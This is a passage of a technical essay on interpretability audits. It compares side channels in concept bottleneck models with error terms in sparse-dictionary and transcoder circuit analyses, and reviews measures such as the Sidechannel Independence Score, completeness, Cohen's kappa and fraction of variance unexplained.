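# What Concept Bottlenecks and Sparse-Dictionary Circuits Leave Unexplained, and What an Audit Can Still Claim

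## The two kinds of explanation and where each leaves something out

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an answer by passing long lists of numbers through a series of layers. These numbers, called activations, have no labels, so reading them reveals almost nothing about why the network gave its answer. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain why. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that safety guarantees based on a partial understanding of a model may fail without notice.

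Understanding of a network is usually partial, and two well-developed families of method leave out different things. A concept bottleneck model has its explanation built in, because the network first maps the input to concepts that people chose and then computes its answer from them. A circuit analysis takes an existing network, rewrites its activations in a learned vocabulary called a sparse dictionary, and traces how the entries affect one another. In practice, neither the chosen concepts nor the dictionary covers everything. Designers of concept models often add a side channel, a set of unlabelled numbers that bypass the named concepts on the way from input to answer. Circuit analysts include an error term for whatever their dictionary fails to reproduce. Both are unexplained parts, meaning whatever an explanation leaves without a human-readable account.

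### Concept bottleneck models and the side channel

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) starts with the example of a radiologist who grades knee arthritis with the help of a model. An ordinary network predicts the grade directly from the x-ray pixels. The paper's network first predicts ten clinical concepts, including bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space, and then computes the grade from those ten values alone. In symbols, c = g(x) and y = f(c), where x is the input, c the concept values and y the answer. The training data must therefore include labels for both the concepts and the answer.

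There are three ways to train the two halves. In independent training, f learns from the true concept labels instead of g's predictions. In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions. Joint training adjusts both at once, with a weight that sets how much correct concepts matter relative to a correct answer. If that weight is low, training for the correct answer can change what g's concept outputs represent.

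In return, the radiologist can intervene on a concept, setting it by hand to see how the output changes. If the "bone spur" is really a flaw in the image, she overwrites that value and the model recomputes the grade. This works because the x-ray can affect the grade only through c. Koh and colleagues already noted that where a second path runs from x to y, nobody can intervene on one concept in isolation.

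With a good list of concepts, a bottleneck model loses little accuracy. On the knee x-rays, the jointly trained model had a slightly lower error than a standard network (0.418 compared with 0.441, in units of the grade). On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour as the concepts, it misclassified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for the standard network.

A poor concept list is a serious problem. In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) defines a concept set as complete when the input X adds almost no information about the answer Y once the concepts C are known. Formally, I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0, where I is mutual information, the amount one variable reveals about another. A concept set with no concept for scales fails this condition if the model must recognise reptiles. He argues that most real concept sets fail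 it too, because labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept a task will need.

*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) measures how much accuracy a concept bottleneck loses when it has fewer attributes. On animal photographs with 50 classes and 85 attributes, a strict model that passes on only yes-or-no concept values classified 92.3% of the animals correctly with all 85 attributes and 68.2% with nine. An unconstrained network trained for the same task reached 92.5%. A linear classifier given the true values of the nine attributes reached only 76.2%, so most of the loss on the animals seems to come from missing attributes. On the bird data, cutting the attributes from 112 to 22 lowered the strict model's accuracy from 69.6% to 47.9%, even though the true values of those 22 would have supported 84.9%. There, the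 loss probably comes more from predicting attributes wrongly, with few others left to make up for a mistake.

The usual remedy is to let some information bypass the bottleneck. The answer becomes y = f(c, z), where z is a side channel that the model also computes from x. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, show that a wide range of designs fit one template, with one predictor for the concepts, one for the side channel, and one that combines the two. In this template, p(y|x) is the sum, over all values of c and z, of p(c|x) · p(z|x) · p(y|c, z). The designs differ mainly in what z is. In the concept memory reasoner, z only selects which of several learned logic rules the model applies to its concepts, so a reader can see the rule but not why the model selected it.

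A model can use the side channel z even when no concept is missing. Debot and Marra give an example in which the answer is yes when exactly one of two concepts holds. No linear formula on the two concepts can express that, however accurately the model predicts them, so a model with a linear last step will use z to carry "the first without the second" and "the second without the first".

The simplest design is the concept residual model, also called a hybrid concept bottleneck model in other papers, from *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021). It places a few unlabelled units next to the named concepts and feeds both to the last network. Since the missing concepts have no labels, the whole model has to be trained jointly, in the hope that the unlabelled units will learn them. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this on artificial data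 with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the correct answer was yes if at least two were true. They labelled two concepts and left one unlabelled unit for the third. The unit did not reliably learn the third concept, predicting it over repeated runs with a score of 0.4 ± 0.4, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It sometimes carried information about the two named concepts instead.

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, attach the side channel at the end. They start with a network that has already been trained. For each concept, they use 50 pairs of images to find a direction in the network's activations that separates images with the concept from images without it. A sparse linear formula on these directions gives a concept score for each possible answer. They then freeze that formula and fit a second one on the full activations to correct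 the concept score's errors. The model's output is the sum of the two scores. Because fitting the second formula doesn't change the first, a user can remove the second and get the pure concept model back. On a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, with 170 concepts, the original network scored 70.1%, the concept score alone 52.0%, and the hybrid 68.0%. The second formula has access to the full activations, so nothing in the design limits it to correcting errors, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues concede that it may dominate when there are too few concepts.

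Concept embeddings hide the extra capacity inside the concepts. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that computes two vectors for every concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them according to the concept's probability. If the model gives a concept a probability of 0.1, the last layer receives one tenth of the "present" vector plus nine tenths of the "absent" one. An expert who knows the concept is present can set the probability to 1, so that the last layer receives only the "present" vector. Training includes random corrections of this kind so that the model learns to respond to them.

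Researchers disagree about whether this design has a side channel. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues regard the vectors as supervised capacity, unlike the free units of a concept residual model, because each pair belongs to a labelled concept. Debot and Marra count the vectors as a side channel because only the probability has a human meaning. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) reach a similar verdict in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, saying that the design favours accuracy over interpretability. The results on animal photographs support the critics. A linear classifier given the true values of nine attributes reached 76.2% accuracy, whereas concept embeddings for the same nine attributes, also with a linear last step, reached 91.9%. The difference must come from information in the vectors that the nine names do not cover. Correcting a concept does not remove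 this information, because both vectors come from the image and the expert only chooses between them.

### Sparse dictionaries, transcoders and replacement models

Circuit analysis mostly concerns language models, which are nearly all transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each one, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Attention layers move information from one token's position to another. The multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) between them process each position separately.

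Examining a transformer one neuron at a time explains little, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The standard explanation for this is superposition, which the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. The features then have to share neurons, which is tolerable as long as few are active at once.

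A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the sharing. It is a small separate network that learns a long list of directions and rewrites each activation vector a as a weighted sum of a few of them:

a = s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … + b + e

Each d is the learned direction of one feature, each s is how strongly that feature is active (nearly all are zero on a given token), and b is a constant. Training rewards close reconstruction and penalises activity. Researchers label the features only after training, chiefly by looking at the texts on which each one is most active. The error term e is the true activation minus the reconstruction.

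A sparse autoencoder describes a state of the network, whereas a transcoder replaces a step of its computation by predicting an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used transcoders to study open-weight Qwen-3 models in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, and they write the transcoder as two operations. The first multiplies the MLP's input by a matrix, adds a constant and applies an activation function, which gives the sparse feature values. The second uses another matrix and constant to turn these values into the predicted output. This replacement is useful because the MLP mixes its inputs in a tangled nonlinear way, while each transcoder feature's contribution to later layers is its value times a fixed direction.

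Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea to a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps to reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. Their largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, had 30 million, with an average of 235 active per token.

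Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder's reconstructions produces a replacement model. It keeps the original attention layers and runs by itself, but it drifts from the original model because small errors in early layers change the inputs to later features, and the errors compound. The best replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on about half of a set of test prompts.

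To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns (how much each position draws on others), its normalization denominators (the numbers used to rescale its vectors), and the error term at every layer and position. They then freeze the attention patterns and denominators at their recorded values and add the errors back in, so the local replacement model exactly reproduces every activation and output of the original on that prompt.

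The exact match cannot show that the original model computes its output with these features. The error term is the difference between the MLP's true output and the reconstruction, so adding it back always gives the true output. Even a dictionary in which no feature ever fired would match exactly, because the error term would supply the whole output. Ameisen and colleagues say that the match does not guarantee a shared mechanism, and compare it to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and departs from it further away. Evidence of a shared mechanism has to come from disturbing both models in the same way and comparing what happens. One reason to expect a divergence is that the added errors are constants. If an analyst suppresses an early feature, the recorded errors stay fixed, while everything downstream in the original network can change.

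They also give a case where the mechanism may differ from the original model's. The prompt is an analogy: Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to what? Transcoders trained separately for each layer show a long chain in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce one another from layer to layer. The cross-layer transcoder collapses this chain into features at layer 1. Its graph is far easier to read, but if the original model builds up the answer step by step, the graph misrepresents the mechanism even though every output matches.

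The result is an attribution graph, a diagram for one prompt and one output. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate outputs. Each edge's weight is the source's activity times the strength of its connection to the target, and the weights of the edges into a feature add up to its total input. These effects are exact given the frozen attention patterns and denominators. For example, the 18-layer model completes the invented name "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", each through features that promote the right initial. These paths meet at features for saying "DAG".

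Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a graph can show how they affect later features but not what caused them. In most published cases, the graph still traces enough steps to be interesting. One exception is a test in which Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in scrambled spelling, and it refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the graph shows features connected with refusal but not what activated them.

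### The two unexplained parts compared

| | Side channel | Error term |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Trained, together with the concepts or after them | Left over: true activation minus the dictionary's reconstruction |
| Where it exists | In the deployed model | Only in the analyst's copy; the deployed model never splits its activations this way |
| Can an operator switch it off at deployment? | Yes, by dropping it or holding it at a fixed value, usually at a cost in accuracy | No, short of deploying the replacement model in place of the original |
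| Traceable inputs | Yes, back to the input, though through steps that nobody has labelled | None in the graph: error nodes have outgoing edges only |
| Pressure that shaped it | The task: it keeps whatever improves the answer | Reconstruction and sparsity: it holds whatever the dictionary could not afford to represent |

The difference in training pressure probably matters most to someone judging an explanation. Training pushes a side channel to carry information that decides the answer, so an auditor should expect to find important information there, including shortcuts. Dictionary training puts no such pressure on the error term, because it penalizes errors of equal size equally, whether or not they affect the network's output. A small error can therefore change the output even when a larger one does not.

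The deployment differences in the table affect what a test can establish. Both families have an explained-only mode, in which the model runs with the unexplained part removed or set to a value that does not depend on the input. A hospital could choose to use a concept model in this mode. For a language model, a test in this mode shows something about the replacement model, which nobody deploys, and applying the result to the original model requires separate evidence.

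The word "residual" has three meanings in this literature, which causes a good deal of confusion. Papers on concept models use it for the side channel, as in "concept residual model". In work on sparse dictionaries, it can mean the error term, which is what the dictionary fails to model. In a transformer, the residual stream is the main path through the network, and it carries both what has been explained and what hasn't. It is safest to use the word only for the stream.

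### What both accounts omit without recording it

A concept model with no side channel, or an attribution graph with no error nodes, would still be an incomplete explanation, because side channels and error nodes don't include everything these methods leave out.

In concept bottlenecks, the main problem is leakage, which is information that a concept's value or embedding carries beyond what its name describes. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits to give the probability that a digit is a four and the probability that it is a five. They then removed every four and five from the data and trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones from these two probabilities alone. Both concepts are false for every remaining image, so the second network should have done no better than chance, but it was right 69% of the time. A probability reflects how far an image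 lies from the boundary of "four", and how much a seven or a nine looks like a four helps indicate which digit it is.

Leakage can carry information about a missing concept even when a model has no side channel. In the artificial task with three concepts, Mahinpei and colleagues also trained a model with two labelled concepts and no free unit, so no part of it was officially unexplained. The true values of those two concepts would have allowed a score of 0.875, but the model scored 0.999 because the exact values it produced for them also carried information about the third.

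Parisini and colleagues distinguish two forms of leakage, in which a learned concept carries more information than the true concept about either the answer (concepts-task leakage) or another concept (interconcept leakage). In their medical example, a model recommends cancer treatment from concepts that a pathologist can read off a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of these concepts expresses. The model may learn to encode signs of spread in the value for grade, so that when a clinician corrects the grade, the recommendation changes for reasons unrelated to grade.

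By Parisini and colleagues' definition, a strict model that trains its halves independently and passes on only yes-or-no values has no leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues are less sure that this design rules leakage out, because they found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more about the data than one would expect. The strict model is also the one whose accuracy fell to 68.2% on the animals. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that some leakage is benign, because it preserves accuracy and still lets corrections to the concepts work. That is a fair defence of leaky models as tools, but the leaked information is still under the wrong label, so an auditor can't rely on the label to know what a value means.

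In a concept bottleneck model, an ordinary neural network maps the input to concepts, and the explanation does not cover this step. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) examined it with tools that show which parts of an input drive a prediction, and found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input, so a model may predict "wing colour" correctly without using the wing.

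The largest unrecorded omission on the circuit side is attention. The local replacement model freezes the attention patterns, so its graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model found the word by matching the second "Aunt" to the first and copying what followed. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" mainly to a feature that activates on whatever text follows "(b)", and omits how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. They found many prompts for which this makes the graphs essentially useless. No error node marks the gap, because error terms measure only how well the dictionary reproduces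 the MLPs.

Standard graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity helps explain an answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress features for being unable to answer. Explaining why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan but declines one about the invented Michael Batkin requires knowing what kept the "can't answer" features inactive for Jordan. Comparing pairs of prompts revealed this mechanism, but that method requires a suspicion of what to look for. Pruning removes still more information. With the default settings, the pruned graph has about a tenth of the original nodes and accounts for about 20% less of the behaviour.

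Feature labels can be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, as a feature for saying "during" should be. They found none. Each candidate was active on only some of the prompts, so the obvious label would have been too broad for every one. Another reason for caution, cited by Shi and colleagues, is that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several common tests. Addition is a rare case where labels can be checked thoroughly, because researchers can plot a feature's response to every pair of numbers below 100. When Ameisen and colleagues did this, they found that they had mislabelled numerous features from example texts alone. For instance, they had taken a feature for "6 plus 9" to be one for sums that end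 in 5. Features for refusal, which come in dozens of variants, can't be checked this way.

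## Measuring how much a concept model relies on its side channel

A side channel is part of the deployed model, so the most direct way to measure reliance on it is to cut it off and count how many answers change. Debot and Marra do this with the Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS), the share of inputs on which a concept model gives the same answer with and without its side channel.

### The Sidechannel Independence Score

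In Debot and Marra's template, the side channel z depends on the input through the factor p(z|x). To cut it off, they replace that factor with p(z), a distribution that is the same for every input, and sum over c and z as before:

p₀(y|x) = Σ p(c|x) · p(z) · p(y|c, z).

This is the explained-only mode of a concept model, and only the concepts can now carry information from the input to the answer. An auditor runs both modes on N test inputs and takes the most probable answer each time, ŷ from the full model and ŷ₀ from explained-only mode. Then

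SIS = (number of inputs on which ŷ = ŷ₀) / N.

A score of 1 means the side channel never changed an answer in the test. The calculation compares the model only with itself, so an auditor can run it on ordinary inputs from deployment without correct labels. For the same reason, a model can score 1 and still be wrong much of the time.

The result depends on the choice of p(z). One option is the marginal distribution, which averages p(z|x) over the training inputs. This is easy when z only selects one of a few rules. When z is a long vector computed from the image, the marginal contains one vector for every training image, and running the model on all of them takes a lot of compute. Debot and Marra use the average vector instead. This is a crude substitute, because the training data may not have included anything like the average vector, and a nonlinear last network may then produce odd outputs.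 Some of the disagreement would then come from the unusual input rather than from missing information. An alternative that takes little compute is to draw side-channel vectors from a hundred or so other images and average the resulting answer probabilities.

The other option is to learn p(z) as part of the model. Debot and Marra do this whenever they train a model to rely less on its side channel. This choice matters most for the concept memory reasoner, whose side channel selects a logic rule. Under the marginal, each prediction still uses a single rule, though which one is uncertain. A learned p(z) lets the model apply all its rules at once, so it can express more complicated relations between concepts and answers.

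Debot and Marra tested several designs on two datasets. CelebA has about 200,000 photographs of celebrities labelled with facial attributes. They removed "male", "young" and "attractive" from the concept list and used them as the answers to predict. The remaining attributes don't fully determine these answers. In MNIST-Addition, the input is two handwritten digits, the concepts say which digits they are, and the answer is their sum, so the concepts fully determine the answer.

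Models trained only for accuracy had low scores on both. On MNIST-Addition this was true even of concept residual models and concept embedding models, whose last network is flexible enough to add two known digits without the side channel. They presumably used it because nothing in their training discouraged it. Models with a linear last step can't compute the sum from the digit labels alone, so they were accurate when they relied on the side channel and inaccurate when they didn't.

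Debot and Marra scored the accuracy-only models with the marginal or the average vector, and the models trained for independence with a learned p(z). Part of the gap between the two groups may therefore reflect the better substitute. That probably doesn't explain all of it, because in a model with a linear last layer, which can handle an average vector, many of the largest weights for "young" belonged to unlabelled units. To score a model with a more favourable substitute, an auditor can freeze the model, fit a single constant z on separate data to maximise agreement, and then measure the score on fresh inputs.

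SIS ignores changes in confidence. If explained-only mode gives a diagnosis a probability of 51% and the full model gives it 99%, SIS counts the two as agreeing, although a doctor would treat those results very differently. SIS also counts leakage as explained, because leaked information stays in the concept values after z is removed. Debot and Marra avoid most of the leakage problem by rounding each concept to yes or no before the last step. With unrounded probabilities, a high score would be weaker evidence.

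### How many test inputs the score needs

The score is a proportion measured on a sample. Debot and Marra bound its error with Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any true agreement rate as long as the test inputs are independent draws. The chance that the measured rate is off by t or more is at most 2·exp(−2Nt²). Setting this to 5% gives

t = √(ln 40 / 2N).

With N = 1,000, t is 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points. The paper's example gives an interval of 58% to 62% for a score of 60% on 1,000 inputs. That is too narrow, since this bound gives 55.7% to 64.3%. Guaranteeing an error below 2 points with 95% confidence requires about 4,600 inputs. With 1,000 inputs, the bound guarantees that error with only 10% confidence.

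Hoeffding's bound is conservative because it holds for any true rate. For a score of 60% on 1,000 inputs, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, which is still wider than the published example. Reducing the margin to 2 points takes about 2,300 inputs. The approximation breaks down near 100%. If the two modes agree on all 1,000 inputs, the true disagreement rate could still be about 0.3%, or about 3,000 changed answers among a million patients.

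Medical data often break the assumption of independent draws. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez trained and tested models on hospital records with 796,250 time steps from 17,289 patients, about 46 per patient. Successive readings from one patient tend to resemble each other, so the useful sample size may be much closer to the number of patients than to the number of readings. Resampling whole patients gives an interval that accounts for this similarity. None of these intervals covers the variation between training runs, so Debot and Marra train each model with three random seeds.

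### Correcting for a common answer

High agreement between a model's full and explained-only modes can mean very little when one answer is common. Suppose a screening model flags 5% of patients as ill, and its explained-only mode labels everyone healthy. The two modes agree on 95% of patients, even though the concepts alone never flag anyone as ill.

The remedy is to subtract the agreement that two unrelated sets of answers would reach by chance. If the full model gives answer k with frequency aₖ and explained-only mode gives it with frequency bₖ, chance agreement is E = Σ aₖbₖ. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between two raters, is then

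κ = (SIS − E) / (1 − E).

In the screening example, E = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95, so κ = 0. For a less extreme case, suppose the full model flags 5% of patients as ill, explained-only mode flags 4%, and both flag the same 3%. Agreement is then 97%, E is 0.914, and κ is 0.65. Reporting agreement separately for each answer also helps. Here, explained-only mode reproduces only three in five of the full model's "ill" verdicts, which a clinician would probably want to know before the overall agreement.

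*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a similar correction by Goel and colleagues, who adjusted for chance when they measured how often different AI models make the same mistakes. The correction matters a good deal for yes-or-no attributes such as those in CelebA, but barely matters on a task with 50 equally common animals, where chance agreement is 2%.

The way a task counts its answers can also make agreement look higher than it is. MNIST-Addition has 19 possible sums. If a program treats each sum as a separate yes-or-no question, two modes that give different sums still agree on 17 of the 19, or 89%. Debot and Marra therefore count agreement on this dataset only when the whole answer matches.

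### What other measures count

Havasi and colleagues measure whether the concepts contain enough information for the task. Their completeness score is

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x),

where I is mutual information. If the concepts supply 1.5 bits of information about the answer, and the concepts and input together supply 2 bits, then C = 0.75. A score of 1 means that the concept set is complete.

Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for images, so Havasi and colleagues estimate them with the model itself. They train a small extra network, q(z|c), to predict the side channel z from the concepts c. The estimate is a ratio. Its numerator and denominator each add the entropy of y, the uncertainty about the answer before any evidence, to the log-probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. In the numerator, z comes from the extra network, and in the denominator, it comes from the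 input. The estimate therefore depends on how good the extra network is, and a few confident mistakes can change it substantially.

Havasi and colleagues trained models on the hospital records and the bird photographs, using growing subsets of the concepts. The score rose towards 1 as they added concepts, as a test for missing concepts should. On the bird photographs, it reached 1 before the accuracy obtainable from the true concepts had peaked. They explain that a concept such as belly colour can help identify a species even when the belly isn't visible in the photograph. Adding such a concept doesn't raise the score, because the model couldn't have got that information from the image.

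They also present the score as a sign of how heavily a model relies on its side channel. Debot and Marra object to this. They imagine a linear model whose concepts suffice for the task, but whose last layer gives every concept a weight of zero and puts all its weight on one unlabelled unit, z. Since the concepts determine z, q(z|c) can reproduce it and the completeness score is 1, yet someone reading the weights would learn nothing about which concepts mattered. Fixing z would make this model give the same answer to every input, so its SIS would fall to the frequency of that answer. The objection seems right to me by definition, because a model can take information from its side channel even when the concepts could have supplied it.

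The score also depends on how people labelled the concepts. Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to give every photograph of a bird species the same attribute labels, so the labels alone identify the species. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, used the original labels, in which one person described each photograph. The two sets agree on only about 82% of image–attribute pairs, and the best classifier trained on the original labels in that study identified 37.5% of the birds. Errors by the single annotators lower that figure, so it isn't an upper limit, but researchers who call this dataset complete are describing the majority-vote labels more than the photographs.

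Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) use a third measure, Concept Channel Importance, in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*. It divides the credit for a model's predictions between the concepts and the side channel in the style of a Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain among its contributors. With two channels, the concepts' Shapley value is

½[v(c) − v(∅)] + ½[v(c, z) − v(z)],

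where v is the model's performance with only the listed channels available. It averages what the concepts add on their own with what they add when the side channel is already there.

This average can hide whether removing the side channel would change the model's answers, which is what an auditor cares about. On a yes-or-no task where guessing is right half the time, each channel receives half the credit if either one alone is enough for perfect accuracy. Each also receives half if neither alone beats guessing but the two together are perfect. Cutting off the side channel changes no answers in the first model but leaves the second no better than guessing.

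In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) report a related measure for Steerling-8B, a language model with a layer of concepts just before its output and a side channel next to them. Each candidate token's score is an exact sum of contributions, so they can calculate how much of a prediction comes through the concepts. This share rose as they trained larger models. However, the side channel can determine which token wins even when its share of the score is small. If the concepts add 10 points to each of two candidate tokens and the side channel adds 0.1 to one of them, nearly all of the score comes from the concepts, but the token with the extra 0.1 wins.

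Low leakage doesn't imply low reliance either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured concepts-task leakage and interconcept leakage in four designs. A concept embedding model scored 0.098 for concepts-task leakage and 0.024 for interconcept leakage. An energy-based concept model, which scores inputs, concepts and answers jointly, scored lowest on both, at 0.0017 and 0.0000, because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so its concept values don't have to carry extra information.

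Saralajew and colleagues used a test that avoids choosing a p(z). They trained separate classifiers, called probes, to reproduce a model's answers from its visible concept scores. For concept embedding models the probes failed, and the missing information about the species was in the embeddings. A successful probe would have been less conclusive, because concept scores can themselves leak the species, which also limits what a high SIS can show. When the team restricted a network to small patches of each photograph, the accuracy of a probe trained on its concept scores fell from 72% to 43%.

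### Why intervention curves do not measure reliance

An intervention curve shows how accuracy changes as an expert corrects more of a model's concepts, usually in random order. Havasi and colleagues used these curves to address the concern that a side channel would make corrections useless. They trained models with side channels on only some of the concepts. On the hospital records, the curves coincided with that of a model trained on all the concepts. On the birds, corrections worked less well with only one or two groups of concepts, but the models soon caught up. They concluded that side channels are fully compatible with interventions.

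That is good evidence that corrections can still work, but it doesn't show that the models made little use of their side channels. For example, suppose a model decides whether a photograph shows a right or a left hand. Its one concept is whether the thumb is on the right, and its side channel encodes whether the palm or the back of the hand faces the camera. When the fingers point up, a thumb on the right means a right hand if the palm faces the camera and a left hand if the back does.

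Suppose that all four combinations are equally common, that the side channel is always correct, and that the model gets the thumb wrong in 20% of photographs. The model is then right 80% of the time, and correcting the thumb raises its intervention curve to 100%. But if an auditor fixes the side channel at "palm", the model gives its original answer on only half the photographs, which is chance. Measuring reliance on the side channel requires changing z, and the intervention curve only measures the effect of changing c.

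Real models show the same combination. Marcou and colleagues trained a model with 20 unlabelled units on the bird data with 22 attributes, and rewarded it for correct answers after all its concepts were corrected. Correcting every attribute raised its accuracy from 68.2% to above 90%. A linear last step like this model's reaches only 84.9% from the true attributes alone, so some of the model's accuracy must have come through the side channel. The reward produces a steep curve without penalising the use of unlabelled units. With 500 units, a model trained without the reward hardly responded to corrections, while one trained with it responded about as well as the smaller model.

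A flat curve also doesn't show, by itself, whether the side channel is responsible. Havasi and colleagues found that jointly trained models with no side channel could get worse as more concepts were corrected, because each correction removed leaked information that the last step had learned to use. Espinosa Zarlenga found that several leaky designs responded to corrections with a complete list of bird attributes but not with an incomplete one, although concept embedding models trained without random corrections improved only slightly with the complete list. Debot and Marra add that a corrected value may be unlike any that the last step received in training.

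### Choosing a measure

| Question | Measure | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the side channel change the answer? | Sidechannel Independence Score | The choice of p(z), the error interval, κ, and agreement for each answer |
| Does the concept list lack information that the task needs? | Completeness score | Who labelled the concepts, and whether they labelled each input separately |
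| How do the two channels share the credit for performance? | Concept Channel Importance | Performance with each channel alone |
| Can a user repair wrong answers by correcting concepts? | Intervention curve | The accuracy of a classifier given the true concepts |
| Do concept values carry more than their names suggest? | Leakage scores | A separate check that the answer depends on the concepts |

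SIS is the first measure to use when testing a claim that a model decides from its named concepts, preferably with the concepts rounded. If SIS is low, the completeness score helps find the cause. Low completeness points to missing concepts, and the designer should look for more. High completeness means the concepts were sufficient, so the problem is how the model uses them. A linear last step may be too simple for the task, in which case a more flexible one could help, or training may not have discouraged use of the side channel.

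## Measuring how much of a circuit analysis is error

An auditor of a concept model can cut off the side channel and count the answers that change. Circuit analysts have more options, because the error term exists only in their copy of the model. They can compare the dictionary's reconstruction with the true activations at one layer, substitute it for them as the model runs, or replace every MLP at once. They can also leave the errors in place and trace how much of one output depends on them. These tests get harder to pass roughly in that order, and a dictionary can do well on one but badly on the next.

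### Variance left unexplained

The most lenient measure looks only at the activations. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) divides the total squared error by the total squared distance of the activations from their average:

FVU = Σ‖e‖² / Σ‖a − ā‖².

Here a is the true activation, ā is its average over many tokens, and e is the error term. For a transcoder, a is the output of an MLP layer. A perfect dictionary has an FVU of 0, and one that always returns the average has an FVU of 1. Many papers instead report the variance explained, R², which is 1 − FVU.

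Ameisen and colleagues report a similar normalized error, averaged over layers, for their largest cross-layer transcoders. It was about 11.5% for the 18-layer research model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, although Haiku's transcoder had three times as many features. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier set of sparse autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet that explained at least 65% of the variance at one middle layer, so their FVU was at most 35%.

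FVU can be low because the activations have high variance, even when the squared error is large. A research log from February 2026, *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, compares sparse autoencoders for two small open language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. With eight active features per token, the FVU at a middle layer was 19% for the smaller model and 4% for the larger one. But the squared error per token was nearly four times as large in the larger model, whose activations had about 18 times as much variance. Replacing the activations with their reconstructions raised prediction loss by 66% in the smaller model and 76.5% in the larger one.

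The log's further experiments weaken its comparison between the two models. These autoencoders were trained on only 10 million tokens. A new one for the smaller model, trained on 50 million tokens, halved the rise in loss to 33% but lowered the FVU only from 19% to 14%. In another pair of runs, with 32 active features and 100 million tokens, the larger model did slightly better. The log is therefore weak evidence that bigger models are harder to reconstruct, but it does show that a model can be badly damaged at an FVU of 4%.

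FVU can also mislead because a network is more sensitive to errors in some directions than in others. To a first approximation, splicing in a reconstruction changes the loss by −g · e, where g is the gradient (the loss's sensitivity to each activation) and e is the original activations minus their reconstruction. An error at right angles to g barely changes the loss, but FVU counts it in full. Shi and colleagues describe an extreme case from work by Braun and colleagues, in which the direction with the most variance at one point in a model had no functional effect after the first token. An ordinary sparse autoencoder used 593 features to represent that direction, while a version trained to preserve the model's output used two.

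### Splicing the reconstruction into the model

To see how an error affects the output, an analyst can replace the activation at one layer with its reconstruction, run the remaining layers as usual, and compare the predictions with the original ones. The usual measure is cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p over a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

A rise in loss means little without something to compare it with, so many papers report the "loss recovered":

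loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_spliced) / (L_ablated − L_original).

L_ablated is the loss after ablating the activation, which some researchers do by setting it to zero and others by setting it to its average. Shi and colleagues warn against comparing the two versions. Suppose the original loss is 3.0 and splicing raises it to 3.3. The dictionary has recovered 96% of the loss if setting the activation to zero raises the loss to 10, but only 85% if setting it to the average raises the loss to 5. The research log on the Pythia models uses a third version that divides the rise by the original loss, so its figures aren't comparable with either.

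Loss depends only on the probability of the correct token. Suppose a model gives the correct token 50% and one wrong token the other 50%. If splicing moves the second half to a different wrong token, the loss stays the same even though the prediction has changed. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence detects this change because it compares the whole distributions:

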